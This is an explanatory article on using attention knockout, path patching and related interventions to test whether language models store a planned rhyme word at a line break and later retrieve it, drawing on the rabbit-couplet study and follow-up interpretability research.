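# Attention knockout and path patching as tests of whether later tokens read a stored plan

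## What would it mean for a later token to read a stored plan?

Attention knockout and path patching both edit a language model's internal computation while it runs. Attention knockout blocks the attention link from one position in a text to a later one. Path patching changes the content sent along such a link while holding the other routes fixed. Both methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, and researchers use them to find out where a piece of information came from.

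Attention knockout and path patching can help settle whether language models plan. A model writes one word at a time, yet it can write a line of verse that ends in a rhyme. It may pick the rhyming word before the line begins and draw on that stored choice as it writes later words. But it could also produce the same line by working out the rhyme only when it gets there.

The example here is a single couplet. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

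### How one position gets information from another

Models of this kind are transformers, a network design that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes step by step. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The line break is also a token, called the newline, and much of what follows depends on it. Each word of the couplet can safely be treated as one token here.

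At each token position, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding that depends mostly on the token itself, then passes through 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to the layers above unless a later component cancels it. After the top layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore predicts "rabbit" from the residual stream at "starving", the position just before it. If the model reads a stored plan just before writing "rabbit", it has to do so at that position.

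A layer has two main parts. The feedforward part works on each position separately. Attention moves content between positions, and it consists of several heads running in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the vector that enters the layer at position $i$. Leaving out normalization, a head computes

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W^O$$

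where the $W$s are matrices that training has fixed and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

Let $i$ be the position of "starving" and $j$ the newline. The dot product of the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ gives a score. The softmax turns the scores for all positions up to and including $i$ into weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values at those positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the stream at "starving". Saying that "starving" reads the newline means that the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is well above zero and that the value $v_j$ carries something that changes what the model goes on to do. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two conditions are separate, since queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

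An attention edge is the link between two positions in one head of one layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers of 8 heads (Jacopin, 2026, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*), so 208 edges connect "starving" to the newline.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The newline's state can therefore depend on "grab it" but not on "hunger", which the model has not yet written, and nothing the model writes later can change that state. If the newline holds a plan, that plan stays fixed while the model writes the line. Because earlier states don't change, software can store each position's keys and values and process only the newest token at each step, as Oakland University's *KV-Cache* shows in an animation of a two-layer transformer.

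Apart from attention, the only thing that passes from one step to the next is the word the model has just written. Suppose the state at the newline helps produce the word "like". Later positions can then read "like" directly, and a comparison about hunger makes an animal likely to follow, whether or not any later position attends to the newline.

The order of the layers also limits when a later token can read the plan. Jurafsky and Martin describe attention as combining the layer-$k$ vectors of other tokens to build the vectors of layer $k+1$. If a 40-layer model assembles "rabbit" at the newline in layer 20, later positions can fetch the word only from layer 21 upward, so the bottom 20 layers at "starving" run without it. If a token in the middle of the line passes the word along, that takes at least one more layer. By contrast, the identity of the words "grab it" is in the residual stream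 from the bottom layer, so a later position can start using it almost at once.

### The rabbit on the newline

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes lines that both rhyme and make sense. The model might improvise, choosing a word that meets both requirements only when it reaches the end of the line. Or it might have candidate words ready beforehand and write towards one of them. The researchers recount in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

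The team used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's feedforward layers using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. The team used the active features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features increased the activity of which others as the model produced a given output.

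Working back from "rabbit", they found that an important part of the circuit sat on the newline, before the second line had begun. Features on the token "it" responded to rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, which in turn fed features at the end of the line that push the model to output "rabbit". Both candidates were active at once, so the model seems not to have settled on one word at the newline.

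A graph of this sort describes the imitation, so the team then intervened in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model ended its line in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from a different poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

They also intervened at one token after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", promoting "green", and recording the probability of a different final word. Only the intervention at the newline had an effect. The words in between also depended on the same features. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that typically precede a comparison, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the transition to one that suited "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit" in *What's the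 Plan?*.

The finding that only the newline matters comes from a sweep over positions in one poem. The best-known number comes from a separate test, in which Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure measures how often injection works. They do not report how often the newline is the only place where it works.

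They also found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model does not always plan, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. No one outside Anthropic can rerun the test to settle the question, because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the paper documents no numerical steering strength, so even an imitation of the test would involve some guesswork.

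### What the experiment left open

Taken at face value, the result shows that changing the newline changes the end of the line, but it provides little evidence about how the effect gets from one to the other.

The attribution graphs were of limited help with this because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the consequence in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a follow-up from the same company. Features at different positions can influence each other only through attention. A line between them in the original graphs sums the influence over every head and chain of heads that could have carried it, and does not show why any of those heads attended where they did.

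The simplest example is a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The old graph showed the model answering "Sally" because of the earlier token "Sally", which is true but explains almost nothing. For the couplet, the graph's line from the newline to "rabbit" fits equally well with "starving" reading the newline directly or with a chain in which "hunger" or "like" picked up the word first and passed it along.

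The interventions also have limits. Injecting "green" proves that a strong signal at the newline can reach the end of the line, but an unedited model might rely on that route only slightly. Suppressing "rabbit" is closer to the natural case, but the team did it by steering in the negative direction, which can do more than remove "rabbit". When the model rewrote the whole line, the intervention also changed the words between the newline and the ending, and those words could have changed the ending by themselves.

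The sweep over positions also cannot show whether later positions read the rhyming sound from "grab it". At those words, as everywhere else, the researchers steered with features for "rabbit", "habit" and "green", and they did not remove the sound.

### Forward and backward planning

"Planning" has two meanings in this work. In forward planning, an earlier representation causes a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one. The rabbit couplet seems to show both, since the features at the newline influence the final word and also "like", one of the words before it.

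In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define forward planning strictly: the model must have an internal representation that causes it to output a specific token or concept more than one step ahead. For backward planning, the representation must also cause the model to produce a context that fits that token. "The capital of Texas is Austin" can involve forward planning without backward planning. A model may well form a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop "Austin" from appearing, but the word "is" would have come next anyway. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun that follows.

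Maar and colleagues define forward planning more loosely, as creating an earlier representation that encodes properties of a later word, and require causation only for successful planning. Hanna and Ameisen's definition is better, at least for the present question. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, could probably predict many future tokens of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but we wouldn't say that such a model plans. Decoding a word from the newline shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it.

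Even the strict definitions, though, don't specify how the plan affects the later word. A representation at the newline could cause "rabbit" because the "starving" position reads it, or because it steered the line towards animals early on and the words already written then led to "rabbit". Both would count as forward planning under these definitions.

### Five accounts of how "rabbit" gets to the end of the line

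The *plan position* is the earlier token where we suspect a plan is stored, here the newline. The *cue* is the earlier text from which the model could work out the plan again, here "grab it".

On the *retrieval* account, which the phrase "reading a stored plan" suggests, the model works out candidate rhymes once, at the newline. When it reaches "starving", one or more heads attend to the newline and copy the planned word, or something close to it, into that token's residual stream, so the model no longer needs the cue.

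With *recomputation*, heads at "starving" attend to "grab it" instead, fetch its sound, and combine it with what the line is about. The model then produces "rabbit" without using information from the newline. This is plausible because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that can produce "rabbit" from "grab it" at the newline may be able to do so again six words later. Recomputation is also close to the improvisation the Anthropic team had expected.

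The two mechanisms can run at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin and also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. In the couplet, the newline might supply the shortlist of "rabbit" and "habit" while the cue also supplies the sound. Blocking only one source might then change very little.

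In *relaying*, an intermediate token such as "Hunger" or "like" reads the newline and keeps a copy of the planned word in its own residual stream, and "starving" reads that copy. Lindsey and colleagues often saw one feature active on many neighbouring tokens, which would fit this account. In the rabbit poem, however, the planning features were active only on the newline, and steering at other tokens had no effect. This is evidence against relaying, but it is not decisive, because the sweep changed one token at a time and so left any other copies intact, and a copy might take a form that the transcoder does not capture.

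Finally, the information may be *stored but never used*. Lindsey and colleagues, among others, have observed that newlines and punctuation marks tend to collect information about the text before them. Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?* that if the newline attends strongly to the rhyme word, its state will encode the rhyme, and a probe can find it there, even when no later computation reads it. The suppression result for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the rabbit poem is evidence against this possibility. But Jacopin found that in Gemma 2 2B the newline's state depends on the word before it, and that replacing that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme left the ending of the next line almost unchanged.

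## What results would separate reading a plan from working it out again?

The rhyme sound in "grab it" could reach "rabbit" by at least four routes. An experiment can distinguish them only by blocking some and leaving others open. In the diagram, "starving" stands for the position where the model predicts "rabbit".

```
Retrieval       "grab it" → newline → "starving"
Recomputation   "grab it" → "starving"
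Relaying        "grab it" → newline → "like" → "starving"
Written words   "grab it" → newline → model writes "like" → "starving"
```

An effect that passes through "like" could come from relaying or from the written word itself. Relaying requires a copy of the plan at that position, while the written word would have the same effect if a person had typed it. An intermediate token could also relay the sound of "grab it" without involving the newline.

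Each handover of information from one token to a later one moves it up at least one layer, so the number of layers limits how many tokens it can be relayed through. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about vision-language models, which take images as well as text, listing the objects in a picture. A record of progress passed from answer to answer would soon run out of layers, so the model has to work out its progress again at every token from the words it has already written. A line of verse needs only one or two handovers, so the argument doesn't rule out relaying in a couplet.

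### Blocking the newline, the cue, both or neither

Suppose that as the model writes the second line, a researcher uses attention knockout to stop every token in that line from reading the newline. Of three more runs, one blocks "grab it" instead, another blocks both, and a third blocks nothing. The researcher then counts how many lines rhyme in each run. The numbers in this table are invented.

| How the model gets the rhyme | Block nothing | Block plan position | Block cue | Block both |
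|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Recomputation alone | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Redundant routes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

If the model only retrieves a stored plan, blocking attention to the newline lowers the rhyme rate by 78 points, while blocking attention to the cue barely changes it because the newline already holds the information from the cue. If the model recomputes the rhyme, these effects are reversed. If the routes are redundant, either source can supply the rhyme, so blocking one lowers the rate by 4 or 6 points and blocking both lowers it by 78. The 10 to 12 percent of lines that still rhyme after the large drops do so by chance.

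The model might also need both sources. Either block alone would then bring the rate down close to 0.10.

The newline itself must still be able to attend to "grab it". If the block on the cue also covers the newline, information about the rhyme never reaches that position. A model that only retrieves would then drop from 0.88 to about 0.10 in that column and look like a model that needs both sources.

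Two of the accounts from the previous section have no separate row. A plan that the model stores but never uses gives the same results as recomputation. Relaying gives the same results as retrieval, as long as the block covers every later token. To separate relaying from retrieval, a researcher could block only the attention from "starving" to the newline. This stops direct retrieval, but "starving" can still read a copy of the plan at "like".

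Information could also get around the blocks in two ways. First, many first lines end in a comma, and Ma and Rui note that the Gemma models treat the comma and the newline as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them. In Gemma, the comma could therefore hold a copy of the cue that neither block touches. Second, the model predicts the first word of the second line, "His", from the newline's own residual stream, so no block on later tokens can keep the newline from influencing that word, which can then influence the rest of the line.

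### When blocking one route changes nothing

Blocking only the newline would give 0.86 with redundant routes and 0.89 with recomputation alone. With 200 couplets per condition, a three-point gap could easily arise by chance. With redundant routes, the newline can supply nearly every rhyme by itself, so the natural conclusion from this test, that later tokens don't use the newline, would be badly wrong.

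Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain the problem. Suppose a component C works if either A or B works (an OR gate). Corrupting only A changes nothing, because B still works, but restoring only A in a fully corrupted run recovers the answer. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks C, and restoring only one doesn't fix it.

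The four conditions allow both kinds of comparison. When both sources are blocked, reopening only the newline raises the rate from 0.12 to 0.84 in a model with redundant routes, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 in a model that relies on recomputation alone. This widens the gap between the two models from 1 percentage point to 71.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the difficulty to a theory of causation that interpretability researchers mostly assume. In this theory, which goes back to David Hume and David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, the effect depends on neither, so removing them one at a time misses both.

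Mueller also warns against joining separate causal findings into a chain. If a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducked, it doesn't follow that he survived because of the boulder. Similarly, the cue in the couplet may well change the newline's state, and the newline may well change the ending, even if the newline doesn't pass on the rhyme. It could be passing on only the topic, or the fact that a line of verse has just ended. Mueller notes that such chains do hold when every path has to go through the middle step, but here later tokens can bypass the newline by reading "grab it" directly.

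Maar and colleagues ran the four conditions on Gemma 3 27B. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both the last word and the newline, which looks most like redundant routes.

### Giving the newline a different rhyme

Researchers can also keep both the newline state and the cue "grab it" available, but make them favor different rhymes. They run the model on another first line, say one ending in "fright", save its state at the newline, and substitute it for the newline state in the carrot poem. Later tokens can still attend to "grab it". If the second line ends in "night", the rhyme came from the newline state, and if it ends in "rabbit", the rhyme came from the cue. Path patching can narrow the test to chosen connections within the model.

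Ma and Rui build this conflict into their definitions. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can read the future rhyme from it unusually well. The position is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its state with one from a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Requiring that particular rhyme guards against the simpler explanation that any damage to the state would upset the line. To check this, they replaced the state at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, and the new rhyme almost never appeared.

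The conflict test can reveal a route that blocking would miss when another route carries the same information. But it measures which source determines the rhyme when the two disagree, and in ordinary text they agree. If the line keeps its old rhyme, the model may not be using the newline, or it may combine both sources and give the cue more weight. For the same reason, a newline that determines the rhyme in half of the conflict runs doesn't necessarily supply half of the rhyme information in a normal run.

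### A stored plan or a copy of the cue

A newline that passes every test so far may still hold no plan. Suppose it holds only the sound "ight", copied from the end of the first line, and the model uses that sound at the later tokens to work out a word that fits. Blocking attention to the newline would still ruin the rhyme, and patching in a newline from another poem would still change it, even though the newline never held the word.

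A test that separates reading a plan from working it out again has to hold the rhyme sound constant. Suppose a model is given two invented first lines. After "The owls came out and circled at great height", it usually ends the next line with "night", and after "He struck a match and held the wick upright", it usually ends it with "light". The experimenter then replaces the newline state in the owl poem with the one from the match poem. If the newline state holds only the sound, the swap should change nothing, because both states hold the same sound. If it holds the chosen word, more of the owl poem's second lines should end in "light".

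Maar and colleagues tried something close to this with steering. They collected first lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light", kept the few after which the model used the expected word at least 80% of the time, and computed the difference between the newline states of the two groups. They then added that difference at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering between whole rhyme families.

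This suggests that the newline in the larger model can carry more than a sound. But this is only one test prompt, and first lines that suggest "night" probably share a mood as well as an ending. The difference may have carried darkness as a theme, which the model could then have used to work out "night" at the later tokens. Pairs of first lines on the same subject would be a better test.

The text up to the line break fixes the newline's state, so that state is the same for every continuation. If half of the continuations end in "night" and half in "light", the newline could have set those odds, but it could not have determined which word a particular continuation ends in.

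The cleanest way to separate a worked-out result from copied ingredients is to give every possibility its own answer. Gandikota and colleagues did this with pictures. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside, say, the star. They then copied internal states into this run from a source run with a different picture and a different question. Each outcome pointed to one kind of content:

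| The model answers with | What the copied state carried |
|---|---|
| its original letter | nothing that mattered |
| the source run's letter | the finished answer |
| the letter in the panel where the source run's answer was | a worked-out location |
| the letter inside the shape that the source run's question named | only the request |

At the colon just before the answer, states from layers 23 to 29 carried a location, and states from layer 30 upward carried the finished letter in at least 95% of cases. The bare request appeared in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. So Gandikota and colleagues could say that this position held something the model had already worked out from the question and the picture. A couplet study could run a similar test using source poems that differ from the target poem in both rhyme and subject. If the target line ended in the source's exact word, that would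 point to a stored word. If it ended in a different word that had the source's rhyme but suited the target poem's subject, that would point to a copied sound.

### Sufficient, necessary, and normally used

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to inferring that the model stores its plan at the newline from the fact that changing the newline changed the rhyme. Activation patching shows that a set of components is sufficient to shift the output, but not that those components are necessary or that no others could do the same.

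Whether a component is necessary also depends on the input, since it means that the output for that input would have been different without the component. An average over many inputs can hide this. If blocking the newline lowers the rhyme rate from 0.90 to 0.86, the newline may have been indispensable in four couplets out of a hundred, or it may have mattered a little in all of them.

Gandikota and colleagues tested both directions in the picture task, where the shape word in the question corresponds to the newline and the colon before the answer corresponds to "starving". They found 16 heads that seemed to carry the location from the shape word to the colon. When they blocked those heads at the colon from reading the text, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. When they changed only the location that those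 heads received from the shape word, the model answered with the new location 89.0% of the time. When they changed the shape word's state but gave the heads its original content, the model gave its original answer in 99.8% of cases. This last result is the strongest evidence against other routes, because it shows that the changed state had almost no influence except through those heads.

Neither sufficiency nor necessity settles whether the model normally uses a stored plan. If there are redundant routes, the model may read the newline in every run even though it could do without it. Injecting "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku showed sufficiency but not normal use. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model in their own main result reads the newline as it writes, or whether the newline matters only when someone has patched it.

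Blocking the cue brings the test closer to normal use, because any rhyme that survives comes from information the newline normally holds. But the newline might be a backup that matters only once the cue is gone. To check this, researchers can leave the cue readable, block or swap only the link from the newline, and measure the probability of "rabbit" as well as whether the line rhymes. If both sources normally add to the score for "rabbit", removing one should lower that score even when "rabbit" stays in first place, a change that the rhyme rate alone would not show.

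### Forced text and free generation

Free generation measures the newline's total effect, including its effect through the words the model writes before the rhyme. To test whether information about the rhyme reaches the "starving" position through attention to the newline, the experimenter has to hold those words fixed and measure only the prediction of the line's last word.

Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and had it continue from "Now there". The model normally writes "are 3". When they steered it towards the answer 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To test whether the steering had only changed the verb, and "is" had then led to "1", they typed "is" themselves without steering. The model never answered "1", so the verb alone was not enough. They could have completed the test by steering while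 forcing the word "are".

Hanna and Ameisen ran the complete version on couplets. They edited rhyme features at the end of the first line to steer Qwen3 models toward a new rhyme. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one the model wrote under steering, and had the model fill it in with and without steering. With steering, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. Without steering, it still completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words in between therefore carried little of the new rhyme, and most of the influence must have come through attention. But the edit was at the end of the first line, where the cue also is, so the result doesn't show whether the model retrieved the rhyme or recomputed it.

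Forcing the original text can bias the test, because the words leading up to "rabbit" may make "rabbit" more likely whatever information the newline holds. Maar and colleagues measured this effect by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model complete the rest. Every model they tested produced the original rhyme more often than chance. So when a researcher forces the original words and blocks both sources, the rhyme rate should be higher than the roughly 0.10 in the table. Forcing bland filler words instead would keep it lower.

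### Why the newline would hold anything useful

A model is trained to predict the next token, which at a newline is the first word of the next line, so it isn't obvious why training would make the model store a rhyme at the newline. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at an early position because it will help later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what it needs to predict the next token, and the same information happens to help later.

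Whether a representation is a breadcrumb is a separate question from whether the model later retrieves it or recomputes it. If a rabbit in the next line makes "His" a likelier first word, the model could represent "rabbit" at the newline to help predict "His", which would make it a breadcrumb, and still retrieve that representation at "starving".

Their test changes how the model learns. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the model's weights as it uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, so training adjusts them by the sum

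$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $i = j$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $i < j$ encourage pre-caching by improving what an earlier position provides for a later one. *Myopic training* drops the $i < j$ terms. The model can still read earlier positions, but training never rewards an earlier position for being useful to a later one. The performance gap between an ordinary and a myopic model measures how much pre-caching helps.

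Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires pre-caching. The model receives a random number $x_n$ at each step and sometimes has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer model, so it does better by computing each one when its number arrives, before the result is useful. Ordinary models did this, and probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer. Ordinary models had a normalized error below 0.1, while myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

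The difference was small on ordinary text. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that could not use earlier positions scored 5.33. Myopic training thus kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier positions, which favours breadcrumbs at that scale. In the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million upward. Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

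*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. Because the same weights run at every position, a computation learned for one position also happens at others. This would explain how a plan could be stored but never used. The model would learn to work out "rabbit" at the end of the line, and the same weights would also do it at the newline as a side effect.

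They also found that myopic training raised the loss of tiny models trained on simple children's stories from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than Wu and colleagues found. The model sizes and texts differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is clearly not always small.

In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues compared how much each feature affects later predictions with how much it affects the next one. The features that mostly affect later predictions contributed less to forecasting the next few tokens, which Rofin and colleagues call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result may not carry over to couplets, since they studied forecasts up to five tokens ahead in general text. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead in general text no better than word frequencies did, but probes at the newline did far better in couplets, where the rhyme comes about eight tokens after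 the newline on average.

How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation that models do before they output anything and measured how much information it contained about later tokens. With text from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. With long path-finding problems, there was also a good deal about tokens further ahead.

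Pretraining may itself discourage planning, because the model receives the correct next word whatever it predicted. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives the "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes.

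## How does attention knockout work, and what does it remove?

Attention knockout blocks an edge by changing the score that a head computes for it, before the softmax turns scores into weights. Let $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ be the score between "starving" at position $i$ and the newline at position $j$. The researcher adds a mask $M_{ij} = -\infty$ to that score and zero to all the others. The new weights are

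$$\alpha'_{ik} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\,(s_{ik} + M_{ik}) = \begin{cases} 0 & k = j \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha_{ik}}{1-\alpha_{ij}} & k \neq j \end{cases}$$

The newline now gets no weight, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The remaining weights must still add up to one, so they all grow by the same factor and their ratios stay the same.

Language models already contain this operation. They add $-\infty$ to the score of every later token, which is what stops a position from reading ahead. Knockout extends the same mask to a few earlier tokens and leaves the model's trained weights alone. For a couplet, the procedure is:

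1. Run the model normally and record whether the line rhymes, or the probability of "rabbit".
2. Choose which positions to stop from reading, which position they may not read, and in which heads and layers.
3. Run the model again with $-\infty$ on those edges, so that everything downstream works with the altered results.
4. Compare the two runs.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 such sentences that the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words. The block applied to every head in a window of neighbouring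 layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and they moved the window up through the network.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35 to 45%. The last position therefore seems to get the relation, "is owned by", first and then use it to retrieve the owner from the subject.

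GPT-2 usually kept its answer when the only part of the subject that the prompt's last position could read was the subject's last token. When it could read only some other part of the subject, the answer typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability. The subject's last token closely parallels a plan position, since the model gathers information there and a later token reads it.

But the subject's last token did not hold the answer in finished form. Geva and colleagues converted its internal state into a ranking of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. When an attention layer's output ranked the right answer first, the subject's own state had ranked it only about 1,000th on average. This method is approximate, but it suggests that the attention heads themselves turned "Beats Music" into "Apple". A large drop under knockout thus means that a later token needs information from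 the blocked position, but that information may be something the model uses to compute the result rather than the result itself.

### What the head reads instead

Take a single head at "starving". It gives weight $a$ to the newline, whose value is $v$. Let $m$ be the average of the values at all other positions, weighted as the softmax weights them after rescaling. Leaving out the output matrix, which multiplies everything equally, the head's output before and after knockout is

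$$o = a v + (1-a)\, m, \qquad o' = m, \qquad o - o' = a\,(v - m)$$

Knockout removes the newline's contribution, $av$, but it also adds $am$, because the freed weight goes to other positions. If those positions carry the same information as the newline, then $v = m$ and the output doesn't change, however much weight the newline had.

As an invented example, suppose the head gives 0.6 of its attention weight to the newline, 0.3 to the cue and 0.1 to the first token of the poem. Each token's value gets a score for how strongly it favours the right rhyme, which is 1 for the newline, 1 for the cue and 0 for the first token.

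| Edit | Newline weight | Cue weight | First-token weight | Rhyme signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Knock out the newline | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Delete the newline's weight without rescaling | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Move the newline's weight to the first token | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Knock out the cue | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Knock out both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

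In the normal run, the newline supplies 0.60 of the 0.90 rhyme signal, or two thirds. Knocking it out lowers the signal by only 0.15, or one sixth, because the cue's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.75 and makes up for most of the loss. The formula also gives a drop of $0.6 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.15$.

Under knockout, the head would produce 0.75 because its attention can shift from the newline to other tokens. The drop to 0.30 under deletion measures how much the newline was contributing before the intervention. That drop is more relevant to whether later tokens normally read a stored plan.

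Deletion has its own drawback because the head's remaining weights add up to 0.4, which never happens in an ordinary run. Moving the deleted weight to the first token avoids this. Many heads already use that token as an *attention sink*, where attention goes when no other token has useful information.

Setting the newline's value to zero while leaving the weights alone also gives 0.30. Geva and colleagues say that zeroing values this way, as Mohebbi and colleagues did, has the same blocking effect as knockout. Both edits stop the same information from passing, but as the table shows, the head's output can differ greatly between them.

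Knockout can also do damage without removing any information. For example, a head with nothing useful to read might put 0.9 of its attention weight on the first token, whose value is 0, while the other tokens share the remaining 0.1 and have an average value of 1. Blocking the first token raises the head's output from 0.1 to 1.0, so the head adds ten times as much irrelevant content to the residual stream as it normally does.

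Something like this may explain what Geva and colleagues describe as a bias towards the first position. Blocking the first token typically caused a substantial drop in the answer's probability, regardless of which word was there. When they left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. A researcher who blocks the entire first line of a couplet will also block this token, but can avoid the problem by blocking only the rhyme word.

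The formula is exact only for a head whose inputs are otherwise unchanged. If the block covers several layers, blocking attention in the lower layers alters the residual stream that a head in an upper layer receives. The newline's value $v$ stays the same because the block doesn't affect the newline's position, but the query at "starving" changes, so $a$ and $m$ both change.

### Self-repair inside attention

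In the example, the cue replaces the newline within the blocked head, at the same step where the block applies. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They illustrate it with a head whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, while suppressing both reduces it to 0. Later layers can also compensate for a block by other means.

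To look for this in real models, they took the 1% of attention weights with the most influence on the output. From these they kept the cases in which every position with more than 1% of the head's weight had nearly the same effect on the output per unit of weight. They then suppressed the two largest scores, separately and then together. In Llama 3.2 1B, on a fact-checking task, suppressing both had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

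That gap is unsurprising, since Edin and colleagues selected cases where the positions were interchangeable. The frequency of such cases is more informative. Every input contained some, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on the thresholds, but they make it hard to dismiss self-repair as rare.

The same problem affects a cheaper method that researchers often use in place of knockout. They compute a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a score changed very slightly. Write $\alpha_k$ for the weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ for how much the output $z$ would change per unit of weight on that position. Edin and colleagues show that

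$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

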